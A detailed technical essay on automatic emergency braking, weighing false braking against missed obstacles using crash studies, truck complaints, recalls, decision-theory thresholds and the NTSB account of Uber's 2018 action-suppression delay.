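If the following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, a loss of 16 to 32 km/h shortens the gap by 7 to 13 metres, and a full stop from 100 km/h shortens it by 42 metres. A car following one second behind at 100 km/h has 28 metres, so it would avoid a collision in the typical Tesla event but hit a car that stopped completely. This fits NHTSA's observation that the gap behind the Teslas did not shrink enough to cause a collision. In dense traffic, with gaps of half a second, even the milder braking would use up most of the gap.

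A driver's ability to override the braking also depends on how hard the car brakes. In the 1.5 seconds a surprised driver might take to press the accelerator, a car loses 18 km/h if it brakes at 3.4 m/s² and nearly 48 km/h if it brakes at 8.8 m/s², so at the higher rate much of the harm is done before the driver acts. Tesla drivers had also switched the function on themselves, and many would have known that the accelerator overrides it, whereas drivers have no such preparation when AEB brakes.

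For the trucks, though, braking force cannot be the whole explanation. Daimler told NHTSA that the vast majority of false activations were very short and slowed the truck by about 5 mph (8 km/h). By the same calculation, that would shorten the gap to the vehicle behind by less than 4 metres. Daimler has an interest in the events looking mild, but if it is right, most of the crashes probably came from a minority of much longer stops or from unusual circumstances. Overdrive's *AEBs ready for prime time?* reported that when NHTSA opened the case, it described events ranging from a brief, partial application of the brakes to a complete stop in the travel lane.

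False braking also creates risks for trucks that cars mostly don't face, such as shifting cargo. One owner told Overdrive that a collision warning flashed and his company's truck braked hard as other vehicles merged ahead of it near Cincinnati. Its load of steel slid forward, and pieces of angle iron punched holes in the sleeping compartment behind the driver. Another driver said that false braking on a snow-covered highway in Pennsylvania almost caused a wreck. Others worried about hanging meat and the liquid in half-full tankers, which keep moving when the truck slows. These are individual accounts, sent to regulators or told to a trade magazine during a dispute over a proposed AEB mandate for trucks, but they are physically plausible.

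Several of the events also involved real objects. The same owner's trucks braked for barriers at a lane shift, for an oncoming vehicle on a bend, and for a car that had moved into a turning lane. Checking whether these objects existed would not have prevented the braking. The system needed to predict more accurately whether the truck would hit them.

When a loaded truck brakes falsely, the cars behind it have the advantage that they can usually brake harder than it can. However, the trailer blocks their drivers' view, so they cannot see that the road ahead is clear or anticipate the stop. If a car does hit the trailer, the car's occupants bear most of the impact. It is worse when a car brakes falsely in front of a truck. If the car stops from 100 km/h at 8.8 m/s² and the truck manages only 5 m/s², the truck driver needs a gap of about 75 metres, or 2.7 seconds, to avoid a collision.

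Reporting may also explain some of the difference. A long-haul truck covers several times the yearly distance of a private car, so it has more chances to brake falsely and to crash. Tesla's file contains thousands of frightening but harmless events. If truck drivers and fleets tend to report only events that involve damage, crashes will make up a larger share of their reports even if the risk per event is the same.

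The Honda case is the closest evidence on false emergency braking in cars, with three alleged crashes in 475 reports. The Tesla result mainly supports the narrower claim that moderate braking rarely leads to a collision when the driver can cancel it.

#### Some false braking has a correctable cause

Daimler offered trucks with three generations of its own Detroit Assurance system or with Wabco OnGuard. In NHTSA's analysis, the three Detroit Assurance versions drew complaints at similar rates, but OnGuard had a significantly lower rate on the same models and model years. This comparison is fairer than one between trucks and Teslas because the vehicles and the work they do are similar. OnGuard might have better perception, or it might brake less readily and miss more obstacles. NHTSA gives no figures for missed obstacles, so it is unclear which explanation is correct.

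In a smaller case with a clearer cause, Paccar, which makes Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks, recalled more than 6,000 model-year 2027 vehicles because their radar could mistake slow or stationary objects in the left lane for vehicles in the truck's path. The software failed to save its settings and used a default that placed the radar farther left than it was. According to Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*, the company had received eight reports by 4 November, none with injuries, and estimated that 0.1% of the recalled trucks had the fault. Correcting the position setting removes this false braking without making the system less likely to brake for a real obstacle.

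### How many crashes emergency braking prevents

Drivers' complaints are seldom useful for studying missed obstacles, because a driver who hits a stopped van usually can't tell whether the sensors failed to register it or the software dismissed it. Researchers therefore compare the crashes of cars with and without automatic emergency braking (AEB). The difference is the benefit of AEB, which a system puts at risk whenever it withholds braking.

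The largest such studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which includes NHTSA and most of the large carmakers in the American market. The government funds it, and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, analyses the data. Carmakers have the same vote as NHTSA, and every decision needs consensus, according to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*. Companies with an interest in the results therefore have a say in what the partnership studies, but the arrangement also gives the analysts equipment records that outsiders rarely get.

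PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) used nine carmakers' data on the equipment in 98 million vehicles, which MITRE matched to 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 states between 2016 and 2023. Cars with AEB struck the vehicle ahead 49% less often than cars without it. The reduction grew from 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% for 2021 to 2023. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) used the same data but separated the crashes by the worst injury to anyone involved.

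Police reports do not record how far each car drove. The analysts solve this by counting how often cars were struck from behind, on the assumption that AEB does not affect this and that cars which drive more are struck more. Before statistical adjustments, the calculation is

reduction = 1 − (striking ÷ struck, with AEB) / (striking ÷ struck, without AEB)

If cars without AEB strike another vehicle 100 times for every 100 times they are struck, and cars with AEB do so 51 times, the reduction is 49%. The analysts adjust for the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and other conditions. They also correct for model years from 2020 on, when few cars lacked AEB, to avoid crediting AEB with the generally lower crash rate of new cars.

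| Crash type and severity | Reduction | 95% confidence interval | Crashes avoided or made less severe (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end, all | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% | 111,000 |
| Rear-end, moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% | 10,400 |
| Rear-end, serious or fatal | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% | 760 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist, any injury | 8.5% | 3.6–13.2% | 390 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist, serious or fatal | 10.0% | 1.5–17.8% | 140 |

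The last column applies each reduction to the crashes that equipped cars still had. Each group includes the more severe ones below it. The pedestrian rows compare cars with and without pedestrian AEB, and pedestrians include people on scooters and in wheelchairs. PARTS suggests the benefit is smaller for the worst rear-end crashes because these often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers.

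The figures already include the effect of whatever plausibility checks the cars had. If a production car hit a stalled vehicle because its system wrongly dismissed the detection, that crash lowered the measured benefit, but the studies do not show how often this happened. Cars with AEB still struck another vehicle in about 115,000 of the crashes, which include cases where the system braked late or the driver had switched it off, as well as cases where it missed the obstacle.

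The method can overstate AEB's benefit when false braking causes crashes. If a car with AEB brakes for nothing and the car behind runs into it, the police report records an ordinary rear-end crash in which the car with AEB was struck. Analysts then count the crash as a sign that cars with AEB are driven more, which makes AEB look more effective. If false braking raised the number of struck cars with AEB by 5%, for example, a measured reduction of 49.1% would really be 46.6%. Correct braking can have the same effect, because a car that stops in time may still be hit from behind. PARTS cites a comparison based on actual mileage that supports its method, so the distortion is probably modest, but the best evidence for AEB's benefit still doesn't measure the harm from false braking.

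The same problem affects any comparison of the totals. The Honda and Daimler files contain 27 alleged crashes, while AEB avoided an estimated 111,000 rear-end crashes. That estimate comes from every police-reported crash in 16 states, but the files include only events that people chose to report in a few models. Still, the difference is so large that AEB in cars almost certainly prevents far more crashes than it causes. Drawing the same conclusion for heavy trucks needs other evidence, because PARTS studied only vehicles below 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes). Within that range, AEB worked better in lighter vehicles, with about 4% fewer rear-end crashes for every 1,000 pounds (450 kg) less weight.

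#### Pedestrians

The pedestrian results are much weaker, and the true reduction in injury crashes could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 13%. AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking is Getting More Effective* attributes much of the difficulty to people being smaller than cars and varying more in size and posture.

Failing to avoid a pedestrian or cyclist does far more harm, however, than failing to avoid the car ahead. About 30% of injury crashes between cars with pedestrian AEB and pedestrians or cyclists were serious or fatal, compared with less than 1% of rear-end crashes by cars with AEB. The pedestrian figure leaves out collisions without injury, but over 90% of pedestrian collisions in the database caused some injury, so including the rest would change the comparison little. A system that treats every missed obstacle as equally harmful will therefore underestimate the harm of missing a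 pedestrian.

#### Darkness, weather and curves

Light, weather, road surface and curves measurably affected how well AEB prevented rear-end crashes. AEB was less effective in bad weather, on poor road surfaces, for older drivers and in full-size pickup trucks.

PARTS found no significant difference in pedestrian AEB performance between light and dark. However, the analysis included only about 4,200 injury crashes involving equipped cars and used a deliberately cautious statistical test, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

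PARTS's latest study, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), looks for conditions in which cars with AEB make up a larger share of crashes than they do on average. Among some 495,000 rear-end crashes, their share was higher on curves, on wintry surfaces and with older drivers. Cars with pedestrian AEB were overrepresented in crashes with pedestrians aged 15 to 19. These results suggest where AEB may help less, not that it caused the crashes or made them more likely than in cars without it. The study did not account for improvements in AEB over the years, and police reports contain too little about how pedestrians moved to explain the result for teenagers.

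Land Line reports that truck drivers also complain of false braking on curves, for instance when the system reacts to a guard rail. Raising the braking threshold on curves would reduce false braking where AEB may already prevent fewer crashes than usual. Better prediction of the vehicle's path could reduce both false braking and missed obstacles.

Both false braking and missed obstacles are more dangerous on winter roads. If snow limits deceleration to 2.5 m/s², a car at 50 km/h must start braking 2.8 seconds before it would reach a stationary obstacle, compared with 0.8 seconds on a dry road. A system that waits as long as it would on a dry road will hit the obstacle. But needless braking is also more dangerous on snow, because the driver behind needs the same extra distance to stop.

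#### What a warning alone preserves

A system that doubts a detection can withhold braking and still warn the driver. The partnership's first study, from 2022, suggests that a warning alone keeps about a third of the benefit of warning and AEB combined. Carscoops reports that forward collision warning alone reduced rear-end crashes by 16% and injuries in them by 19%. With AEB added, the reductions were 49% and 53%.

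Of 1,000 rear-end crashes that would happen without warnings or automatic braking, the two together prevent about 490, and warnings alone about 160. Suppose a new plausibility check wrongly dismisses 3% of the real obstacles for which the system would otherwise have acted. If the system then does nothing, about 15 of the 490 crashes happen after all. If it still warns the driver, about 10 do. These figures assume that the dismissed obstacles are typical. If the check mainly rejects obstacles that appear suddenly, warnings will prevent fewer crashes because drivers will have less time to react.

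In AAA's track tests at 45 mph (72 km/h), three of four 2024 cars stopped before hitting a stationary car, while none of the 2017 and 2018 models did. This suggests that as the systems improve, withholding braking for a real obstacle becomes more likely to allow a crash that braking would have prevented.

### Drivers who distrust the system or switch it off

False braking does indirect harm when it leads drivers to turn the function off, because they then lose its help with real obstacles, including those the system would have detected with high confidence.

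Truck drivers' comments to American regulators show how this distrust develops. One man who had driven trucks with AEB for five years called it a great tool in clear, dry conditions with normal traffic, but "horrible" in blinding rain, in freezing precipitation or when a bridge cast a dark shadow. Another would reconsider his opposition only if false activations stopped entirely. Overdrive found that many commenters objected less to the technology than to its current performance. People who had bad experiences are more likely to comment on a proposed rule, so their comments are weak evidence of what drivers in general think.

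We lack good measurements of how many drivers switch AEB off because of false braking. The PARTS studies record whether a car left the factory with AEB, not whether it was on at the time of the crash. PARTS cites earlier research in which drivers used lane-keeping systems less than the other functions studied, including AEB. This suggests that drivers leave AEB on more often than lane-keeping systems, but it doesn't show how many switch AEB off or why.

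If 3% of drivers switched off both warning and braking, and their crash risk was average, about 15 of the 490 prevented crashes would happen after all. The check that silently dismissed 3% of real obstacles would lead to the same loss. If false braking drives more than 3% of drivers to switch the system off, and such a check would keep them from doing so, the check prevents more crashes than it causes. If hardly anyone switches AEB off, this is only a weak argument for stricter checks. The loss is smaller when drivers switch the system off only temporarily, and those who switch it off may be more careful or more reckless than average.

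Distrust of adaptive cruise control matters less for safety. A driver who stops using it after unexplained braking goes back to controlling speed with the pedals, and AEB, which works separately, stays on. The danger is that a driver who doesn't know which function braked may switch off AEB, even though cruise control caused the braking.

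## Calculating when a doubtful detection should trigger braking

Failing to brake for a real obstacle usually does far more harm than braking unnecessarily, but a system may make many false detections for every real emergency. Decision theory accounts for both severity and frequency by comparing the average harm of braking with that of not braking across similar cases.

### The threshold

Let p be the probability that the obstacle is real, given everything the system has measured. C_false is the harm of braking for nothing, including the risk to following traffic. C_missed is the harm that braking would avert if the obstacle is real. Braking does needless harm only when nothing is there, so its average harm is (1 − p) × C_false. Withholding does harm only when something is there, so its average harm is p × C_missed. Braking is the better choice when

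p × C_missed > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

If missing a real obstacle is 1,000 times worse than braking for a false detection, the system should brake whenever the probability that the obstacle is real exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. For detections at that threshold, it would brake falsely about 1,000 times for each real obstacle.

A ratio of 1,000 would be right if one false emergency braking in 1,000 led to a crash, every missed obstacle led to an equally serious crash, and nothing else mattered. Nobody has measured the true figure. The share of complaints that allege a crash, such as three in 475 for Honda, is only a rough guide.

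C_missed also shrinks as the obstacle gets closer, because late braking prevents less harm. If harm rises with the square of the impact speed, full braking from 50 km/h prevents almost two thirds of the harm when it starts half a second before impact, but only about 13% when it starts a tenth of a second before. With the ratio of 1,000 for a fully avoidable collision, the threshold has risen to 0.8% by then.

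An early Volvo V70 prototype, described in *Decision Making for Collision Avoidance Systems* (Jansson, Johansson and Gustafsson, 2002), had a far stricter condition. The car, which had a radar and a laser radar, was designed to brake only when the calculated probability of a collision reached one, taking into account everything the driver might still do. The researchers ranked never braking faultily above the conflicting goal of avoiding all collisions, partly because drivers must accept the system and the law forbids it to create hazards. Braking that late reduced the impact speed by 10 to 17 km/h in tests at 30 to 70 km/h against a stationary inflatable car.

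Their software estimates each object's position and motion, and the uncertainty of that estimate. It projects both vehicles up to 1.5 seconds ahead and adds up the probability of every relative position in which they would overlap. In a companion paper, *A Probabilistic Approach to Collision Risk Estimation for Passenger Vehicles*, Jansson and Gustafsson set the threshold high enough that none of three simulated near misses triggered the brakes. They chose it to pass those tests, without assigning a numerical penalty to needless braking or to failing to brake.

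Turning the formula round gives the cost ratio that any threshold implies. A system that brakes only when p exceeds 99% treats a false braking as 99 times worse than a miss. It would be unfair to read the Volvo work this way, though, because its probability answers a different question. It concerns whether two vehicles will meet, assuming that the tracked object exists. The probability that matters for a doubtful detection has two factors:

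probability of collision = probability that the object exists × probability of collision if it exists

When the researchers drove the prototype in real traffic with its braking disabled, the first factor seemed to cause every faulty decision, through a false target, an erroneous measurement or a badly started track. The prototype guarded against false targets with a fixed rule that both sensors had to detect the object, which caused missed interventions when the laser radar failed to detect the inflatable car.

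*Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty* (2026) still leaves out the first factor. It calculates the probability that a car's stopping distance exceeds the gap ahead, but defers measurement noise, sensor dropouts and hidden objects to future work.

### Base rates and the break-even ratio

The value of p depends on how common real emergencies are as well as on the quality of the sensors. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, point out that even a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate can be wrong most of the time it sounds, because collisions are so rare. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a detection is real once it has passed a check:

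p = real detections that pass / (real detections that pass + false detections that pass)

The following numbers are illustrative. In a million kilometres, a car meets 10 real emergencies and makes 1,000 false detections that would trigger braking. Before any check, the probability p that a detection is real is 10/1,010, or about 1%. The car then applies a check that passes 99% of real detections and 1% of false ones. On average, 9.9 real detections and 10 false ones pass, so p rises to about 50% for those. Among the rejected detections, 0.1 are real and 990 are false, so p falls to about 0.01%.

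The check prevents 990 false brakings and misses 0.1 real obstacles. The break-even ratio is 990 / 0.1 = 9,900, so the check is worthwhile only if a miss is less than 9,900 times as bad as a false braking.

If a false braking counts as one unit of harm and a miss as 1,000, a car that never brakes causes 10,000 units of harm per million kilometres, while one that brakes for every detection causes 1,000. The check reduces this to 110, with 10 from the remaining false brakings and 100 from the occasional miss. If a miss were 20,000 times as harmful as a false braking, however, the check would raise the total from 1,000 to 2,010, and braking for every detection would be better.

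The break-even ratio changes quickly with the share of real obstacles that pass, and slowly with the share of false detections:

| Real obstacles passed | False detections passed | False brakings prevented | Real obstacles lost | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1% | 990 | 0.01 | 99,000 |
| 99% | 1% | 990 | 0.1 | 9,900 |
| 99% | 10% | 900 | 0.1 | 9,000 |
| 99% | 50% | 500 | 0.1 | 5,000 |
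| 95% | 1% | 990 | 0.5 | 1,980 |
| 90% | 1% | 990 | 1 | 990 |

A check that stops only half of the false detections can be better than one that stops 99% of them, if it rejects fewer real obstacles. Better sensors also weaken the case for checking, so a plausibility check that was right for one generation of sensors can do net harm in the next. If an improved radar produced only 100 false detections instead of 1,000, the check in the second row would prevent 99 false brakings and still cause 0.1 misses, so its break-even ratio would drop to 990.

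Measured pass rates allow the same calculation for a real prototype. In *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking*, the camera confirms a radar object if enough of the pixels at that spot form edges. On 317 labelled images, raising the required share from 2.5% to 8% cut false confirmations from 80 to 24 but raised misses from 1 to 29, so it prevented two false confirmations for each additional miss. But half of those images showed an obstacle. With 100 false detections for every real one, the same pass rates would prevent about 200 false confirmations for each additional miss. The stricter setting would still be the wrong choice if a miss were 1,000 times as harmful as a false braking.

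The developers kept the 2.5% setting, although 8% is optimal by the Youden index, a standard statistic that gives equal weight to the share of real obstacles accepted and the share of false detections rejected.

Drivers' distrust can affect the threshold more than the crash risk of a false braking does. Suppose one false braking in 100 leads a driver to switch the system off for good, with 100,000 km still to drive. At 10 emergencies per million kilometres, that driver goes unprotected in one emergency on average, a loss of 1,000 units. Spread over 100 false brakings, this adds 10 units to each, so C_false rises from 1 to 11 and the threshold from 0.1% to 1.1%. Distrust is therefore a better reason to brake less readily than the danger of any one stop, but its effect depends on the switch-off rate, which is unknown.

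### When the probability is wrong

The threshold works only if the confidence score used for p is calibrated, so that, for example, nine in ten detections with a score of 0.9 are real. A score calibrated on one set of data can still be badly wrong on another.

At the 2.5% setting, 77% of the radar and camera prototype's confirmed detections were real in controlled daytime driving, but only 27% were real in the evening. The counts implied by the paper's published figures suggest that the share fell because obstacles were rarer, although the paper attributes the fall to street lighting and reflective surfaces. Obstacles were present in 63 of 99 daytime images but only 14 of 92 evening images. The check worked as well in the evening as in the daytime, wrongly passing about half of the images without an obstacle in both cases (19 of 36 in the daytime and 38 of 78 in the evening). A system that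 applied the daytime figure of 77% in the evening would therefore greatly overestimate the chance that a confirmed detection was real.

Very low thresholds are also hard to verify. If engineers examined 1,000 rejected detections and found that none was real, the true rate of real obstacles could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. That is three times the 0.1% threshold, so the system might be wrong to reject them. Engineers would need about 3,000 such detections with no real obstacles to show that the rate was below 0.1%, and the result would hold only for the conditions in which the cars collected them.

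When a system's perception is too uncertain to rely on, the system can fall back on a prior probability. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026), which concerns planning from camera images in general, proposes ignoring the perception model when its uncertainty is high and treating all possible values as equally likely. A more gradual version gives the model's estimate less weight as uncertainty grows. For an obstacle that is either real or not, equal likelihood makes p 50%. The 1% base rate in the example above would be a more sensible prior, but with a threshold of 0.1% the car should brake in either case. SMIRK, by contrast, rejects a pedestrian who looks unfamiliar and does not brake.

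### Choosing among several responses

A system that can also warn or brake gently should calculate the average harm of each response and choose the smallest:

average harm = p × harm if the obstacle is real + (1 − p) × harm if it is not

The figures in this table are illustrative and are again in units of one false full braking. The 700 for a warning is based on the assumption, in line with the American crash data, that a warning alone keeps about a third of the benefit.

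| Response | Harm if the obstacle is real | Harm if it is not | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 1,000 | 0 | below 0.007% |
| Warn | 700 | 0.02 | 0.007% to 0.06% |
| Brake gently | 400 | 0.2 | 0.06% to 0.2% |
| Brake fully | 0 | 1 | above 0.2% |

Each boundary comes from applying the original formula to the differences in harm between neighbouring responses. Moving from gentle to full braking adds 0.8 units of harm if the obstacle is false and averts another 400 if it is real, so the boundary is 0.8/400.8, or 0.2%. Adding milder responses doubles the probability of a real obstacle needed to justify full braking, from 0.1% to 0.2%, but it also lets the car respond to detections it would otherwise have ignored.

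A middle response is worth using only if it does little harm relative to the harm it prevents. If gentle braking did half as much harm as full braking when the detection was false, but prevented only a third of the harm when the obstacle was real, it would not be the best choice at any value of p.

The harm from a needless warning depends partly on whether the driver can make sense of it. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguish false alarms, which match no threat and cannot be interpreted by the driver, from unnecessary alarms, which occur when the algorithm classifies a situation as hazardous but the driver does not. A warning about an object that does not exist is a false alarm in this sense, so the 0.02 in the table may be too low for it.

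Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the same logic to argue for earlier, smoother braking. Their proposed system increases deceleration gradually, so that a false detection neither jolts the driver nor surprises the car behind. They conclude that designers could then accept more false positives in return for fewer misses. In the formula, if smoother braking cut C_false to a fifth of its value and still averted the same harm, the threshold would fall from 0.1% to 0.02%. However, gentle braking averts the same harm only if it starts early enough.

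Systems with several braking levels do not necessarily use them to handle doubt. The emergency brake modelled in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) applies no braking, light braking or maximum braking, depending on the time to collision and an index of how safe the situation would be with a human driver. It never brakes for an undetected obstacle. The level therefore depends on how urgent the situation is, not on how likely the obstacle is to exist. *The Safety Shell* (2023) reports that, in an automated vehicle with several parallel control channels, the two designs that enforced a single fixed intervention braked severely when one channel detected a ghost object.

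### The value of waiting

The same arithmetic can be used to value the option of waiting for more sensor frames. Waiting allows a better-informed decision but leaves less distance in which to stop.

Suppose a detection has a p of 1% and a miss would cause 1,000 units of harm. Braking at once causes 0.99 units of harm on average. If the check from the earlier example takes 0.2 seconds and the car is still far enough away to stop afterwards, waiting causes an average of 0.1 units from real obstacles that the check wrongly rejects and 0.01 from false detections that it lets through. The total is 0.11, so the car should wait.

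The answer reverses if the car has already reached the last braking point. When full braking starts δ seconds too late, the car hits the obstacle with the following share of its original energy, where a is the deceleration and v the speed:

share of energy left = 2aδ / v

At 50 km/h, with braking at 8.8 m/s², a delay of 0.2 seconds leaves the car with 25% of its kinetic energy, so it hits the obstacle at about 25 km/h. If harm is proportional to that energy, a real obstacle that passes the check now results in about 250 units of harm instead of none. The average harm from waiting rises to 2.6 units, so braking at once is better. Waiting would be better only up to about 0.07 seconds past the last braking point, which is less than one frame at ten frames per second.

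Further evidence also has no value if it cannot change the decision. In *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply this principle to automated vehicles that can query a larger but slower model over a network. Their software constructs several plausible versions of the scene, plans a path for each, and estimates how much the plan would improve if the true version were known. It queries the larger model only if the expected improvement justifies the delay and cost, since an answer that arrives after the decision is useless. In a driving simulator, this method made half as many unnecessary requests as querying at fixed intervals.

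For emergency braking, this can make a second check unnecessary. A detection that has passed the 99% check has a p of about 50%. If it then failed a second, independent check of the same quality, p would fall back to 1%, which is still ten times the threshold of 0.1%. The car should brake whatever the second result is, so waiting for that result has no benefit.

Few emergency braking systems calculate any of this on the road. Designers usually fix the waiting time in advance, sometimes with exceptions that approximate the calculation. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* describes a system that takes ten laser scans a second and normally brakes only if an object in the braking zone persists for two scans. If the object is new, very close and wide enough to block the path, the system brakes without waiting for the second scan. *A framework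 and automotive application of collision avoidance decision making* (Jansson and Gustafsson, 2008) describes a more general method, which uses random sampling while the vehicle is moving to estimate the risk of a faulty intervention and the consequences of different actions.

A simulation in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) illustrates the danger of delayed braking at higher speeds. When the vehicle ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, the controller treated it as a new object on its return. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the highway runs ended in a collision. The delay happened because the controller had lost the object, but a deliberate delay of the same length would use up the same distance.

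Jones describes a similar trade-off for warnings in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*. An earlier alert gives the driver more time to respond but is more often unnecessary, because a sensor is wrong or the hazard disappears by itself.

### The driver as a backstop

Many designers, including SMIRK's, justify restraint on the grounds that an attentive driver can still brake if the system wrongly fails to, whereas nobody can undo a sudden stop. Jansson and colleagues insist that the driver keeps final responsibility and that the system must not brake while the driver can still avoid a collision by braking or steering.

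The formula can include the probability b that the driver would avoid the collision anyway. Automatic braking then prevents only (1 − b) of the expected harm. If b is 90%, the expected harm from a miss falls from 1,000 to 100, and the threshold for braking rises from 0.1% to 1%.

Averages for all driving give a misleading value of b. Suppose, for illustration, that drivers watch the road 95% of the time, and that a watching driver brakes in time for 99% of real obstacles while a distracted one does so for 20%. Of 10,000 obstacles, drivers brake in time for 9,505, so b appears to be 95%. But the emergency brake is needed only for the other 495, where the driver has already failed to brake in time, and 400 of those drivers are distracted. The ten real emergencies in the earlier example are also cases where the driver has already failed to brake in time, so reducing that number to allow for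 the driver's help would count that help twice.

The driver's behaviour does support not braking in another way, because it is evidence of whether the obstacle is real. If watching drivers brake for 99% of real obstacles and almost never for false detections, then a watching driver's failure to brake lowers p, the probability that the obstacle is real, from 1% to about 0.01%, and the system should not brake. A distracted driver's failure to brake lowers p only to 0.8%, so the system should brake. The inference fails when the driver is watching but cannot see, for example at night or in glare, which is when radar is most useful.

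Systems could therefore require stronger evidence before braking when the driver is attentive than when the driver is not. The Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, describes this idea for warnings, which a system could delay or make less intrusive while the driver is paying attention to the vehicle ahead. *A Probabilistic Framework for Decision-Making in Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Brännström, Sandblom and Hammarstrand, presents a method that estimates whether the driver judges the situation critical and would accept an intervention, and allows earlier braking when acceptance is likely.

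Software can also try to predict whether the driver will brake. Wang, Xi and Zhao (2018), in *Learning and Inferring a Driver's Braking Action in Car-Following Scenarios*, trained a model on records from 49 drivers, using speed, distance, relative speed and time to collision. It correctly identified 84% of the moments when drivers braked and 97% of those when they did not. In the remaining 3% of non-braking moments, it predicted braking that did not happen. If a system withheld its own braking because of such a prediction, neither the system nor the driver would brake. The records came from everyday car-following, so the error rate in emergencies could be higher.

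The other half of the asymmetry is also overstated. A system can release the brakes as soon as new frames show an empty road, whereas a collision cannot be reversed. At 8.8 m/s², a false braking that ends after 0.3 seconds slows the car by less than 10 km/h. Anyone who counts on the car's own driver to correct a missed obstacle should also count on the following driver, who at least has brake lights as a warning, to respond to a false braking. Most of the danger that SWOV associates with groundless braking disappears when nobody is following, so a car that monitors the road behind could use a lower braking threshold when that road is clear.

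The value of b can also fall over time. A driver who has often seen the car brake correctly may watch the road less, so as the system improves, its designers can rely less on the driver to respond to obstacles it dismisses.

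## Withholding or delaying the braking

If a system withholds braking and the obstacle is real, avoiding a collision depends on the driver, a later sensor frame or another system. There are four ways to withhold braking. The system can discard the object, as SMIRK does with a pedestrian who looks unfamiliar, and later frames don't bring it back. It can keep tracking the object for a fixed time and then decide again. Its designers can exclude classes of objects or ranges of speed in advance, so that it never brakes for those objects or at those speeds, however strong the evidence. Or someone can switch the function off, which prevents it from braking for real and false detections alike.

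Discarding a detection or waiting before braking depends on the evidence about that detection, so better checks make both safer. Exclusions apply regardless of that evidence, but they are predictable. The manufacturer can warn drivers in the manual that the car does not brake for pedestrians above a certain speed, but it can't predict which pedestrian the software will mistake for a shadow.

The Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 had some version of all four. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash second by second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

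### Excluding stationary objects or higher speeds

Radar directly measures how fast the gap to an object is closing. If the gap closes at the car's own speed, the object is stationary. Most stationary objects near a road are bridges, signs, guard rails and parked cars that the car will never hit, so designers have a strong reason to exclude stationary objects altogether. A filter that reacts only to objects the radar has detected moving removes nearly all of these false detections.

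The same filter removes any car that stopped before coming into radar range, such as the last one in a traffic jam. If the vehicle ahead swerves around a stalled car, the radar detects the stalled car late and has never detected it moving. The filter can also remove a lorry crossing the road at a right angle, because the lorry's own motion hardly takes it towards or away from the radar, so it appears stationary. Narrower filters lose fewer real obstacles. The system can accept a stationary object once the camera confirms it, or ignore only objects at listed places, as Tesla planned in 2016.

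It is hard to tell from crash records how often such filters have mattered. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) survey four fatal collisions of vehicles under automated control in *Perception Simplex*. In two, the system did not detect a truck in its path, and in a third it did not detect a crash attenuator, the cushion that protects the end of a road barrier. They caution that these short descriptions may not give the cause. "Not detected" can mean either that the sensors registered nothing or that the software dismissed what they registered, which would count as withholding.

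In either case, the driver was the remaining safeguard. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016 included the driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation, as did that of a crash in Culver City, California, in 2018. A driver whose car has braked correctly for months has little reason to suspect that it ignores certain kinds of obstacle.

A maximum operating speed works in a similar way. The Volvo XC90 that Uber modified came with an emergency braking system called City Safety, which could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph (69 km/h). The speed limit at the crash site was 45 mph, so a driver keeping to it could have been just outside that range. Makers have a reason to set a maximum, because a faster car must start braking earlier and the system must decide on weaker evidence, but a pedestrian hit at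 a higher speed is also more likely to die.

### Uber's action suppression

Uber's developmental automated driving system did all the driving on routes that Uber had mapped. A human operator in the driver's seat supervised it and was supposed to take over in an emergency.

In ordinary traffic, the system changed speed and direction gradually. It treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it began what Uber called action suppression. It withheld the planned braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it verified the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when the second began.

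Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the vehicle perform unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. According to the *Vehicle Automation Report* from the NTSB's investigation, the operator was the main safeguard and had to judge whether the threat of a collision was real or the system had made a mistake.

If the hazard remained after the one-second delay and the car could still avoid the collision within its limits of 7 m/s² for deceleration and 5 m/s³ for jerk, it braked up to those limits. If it could not, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually, and did not use its full permitted braking to make the collision less severe.

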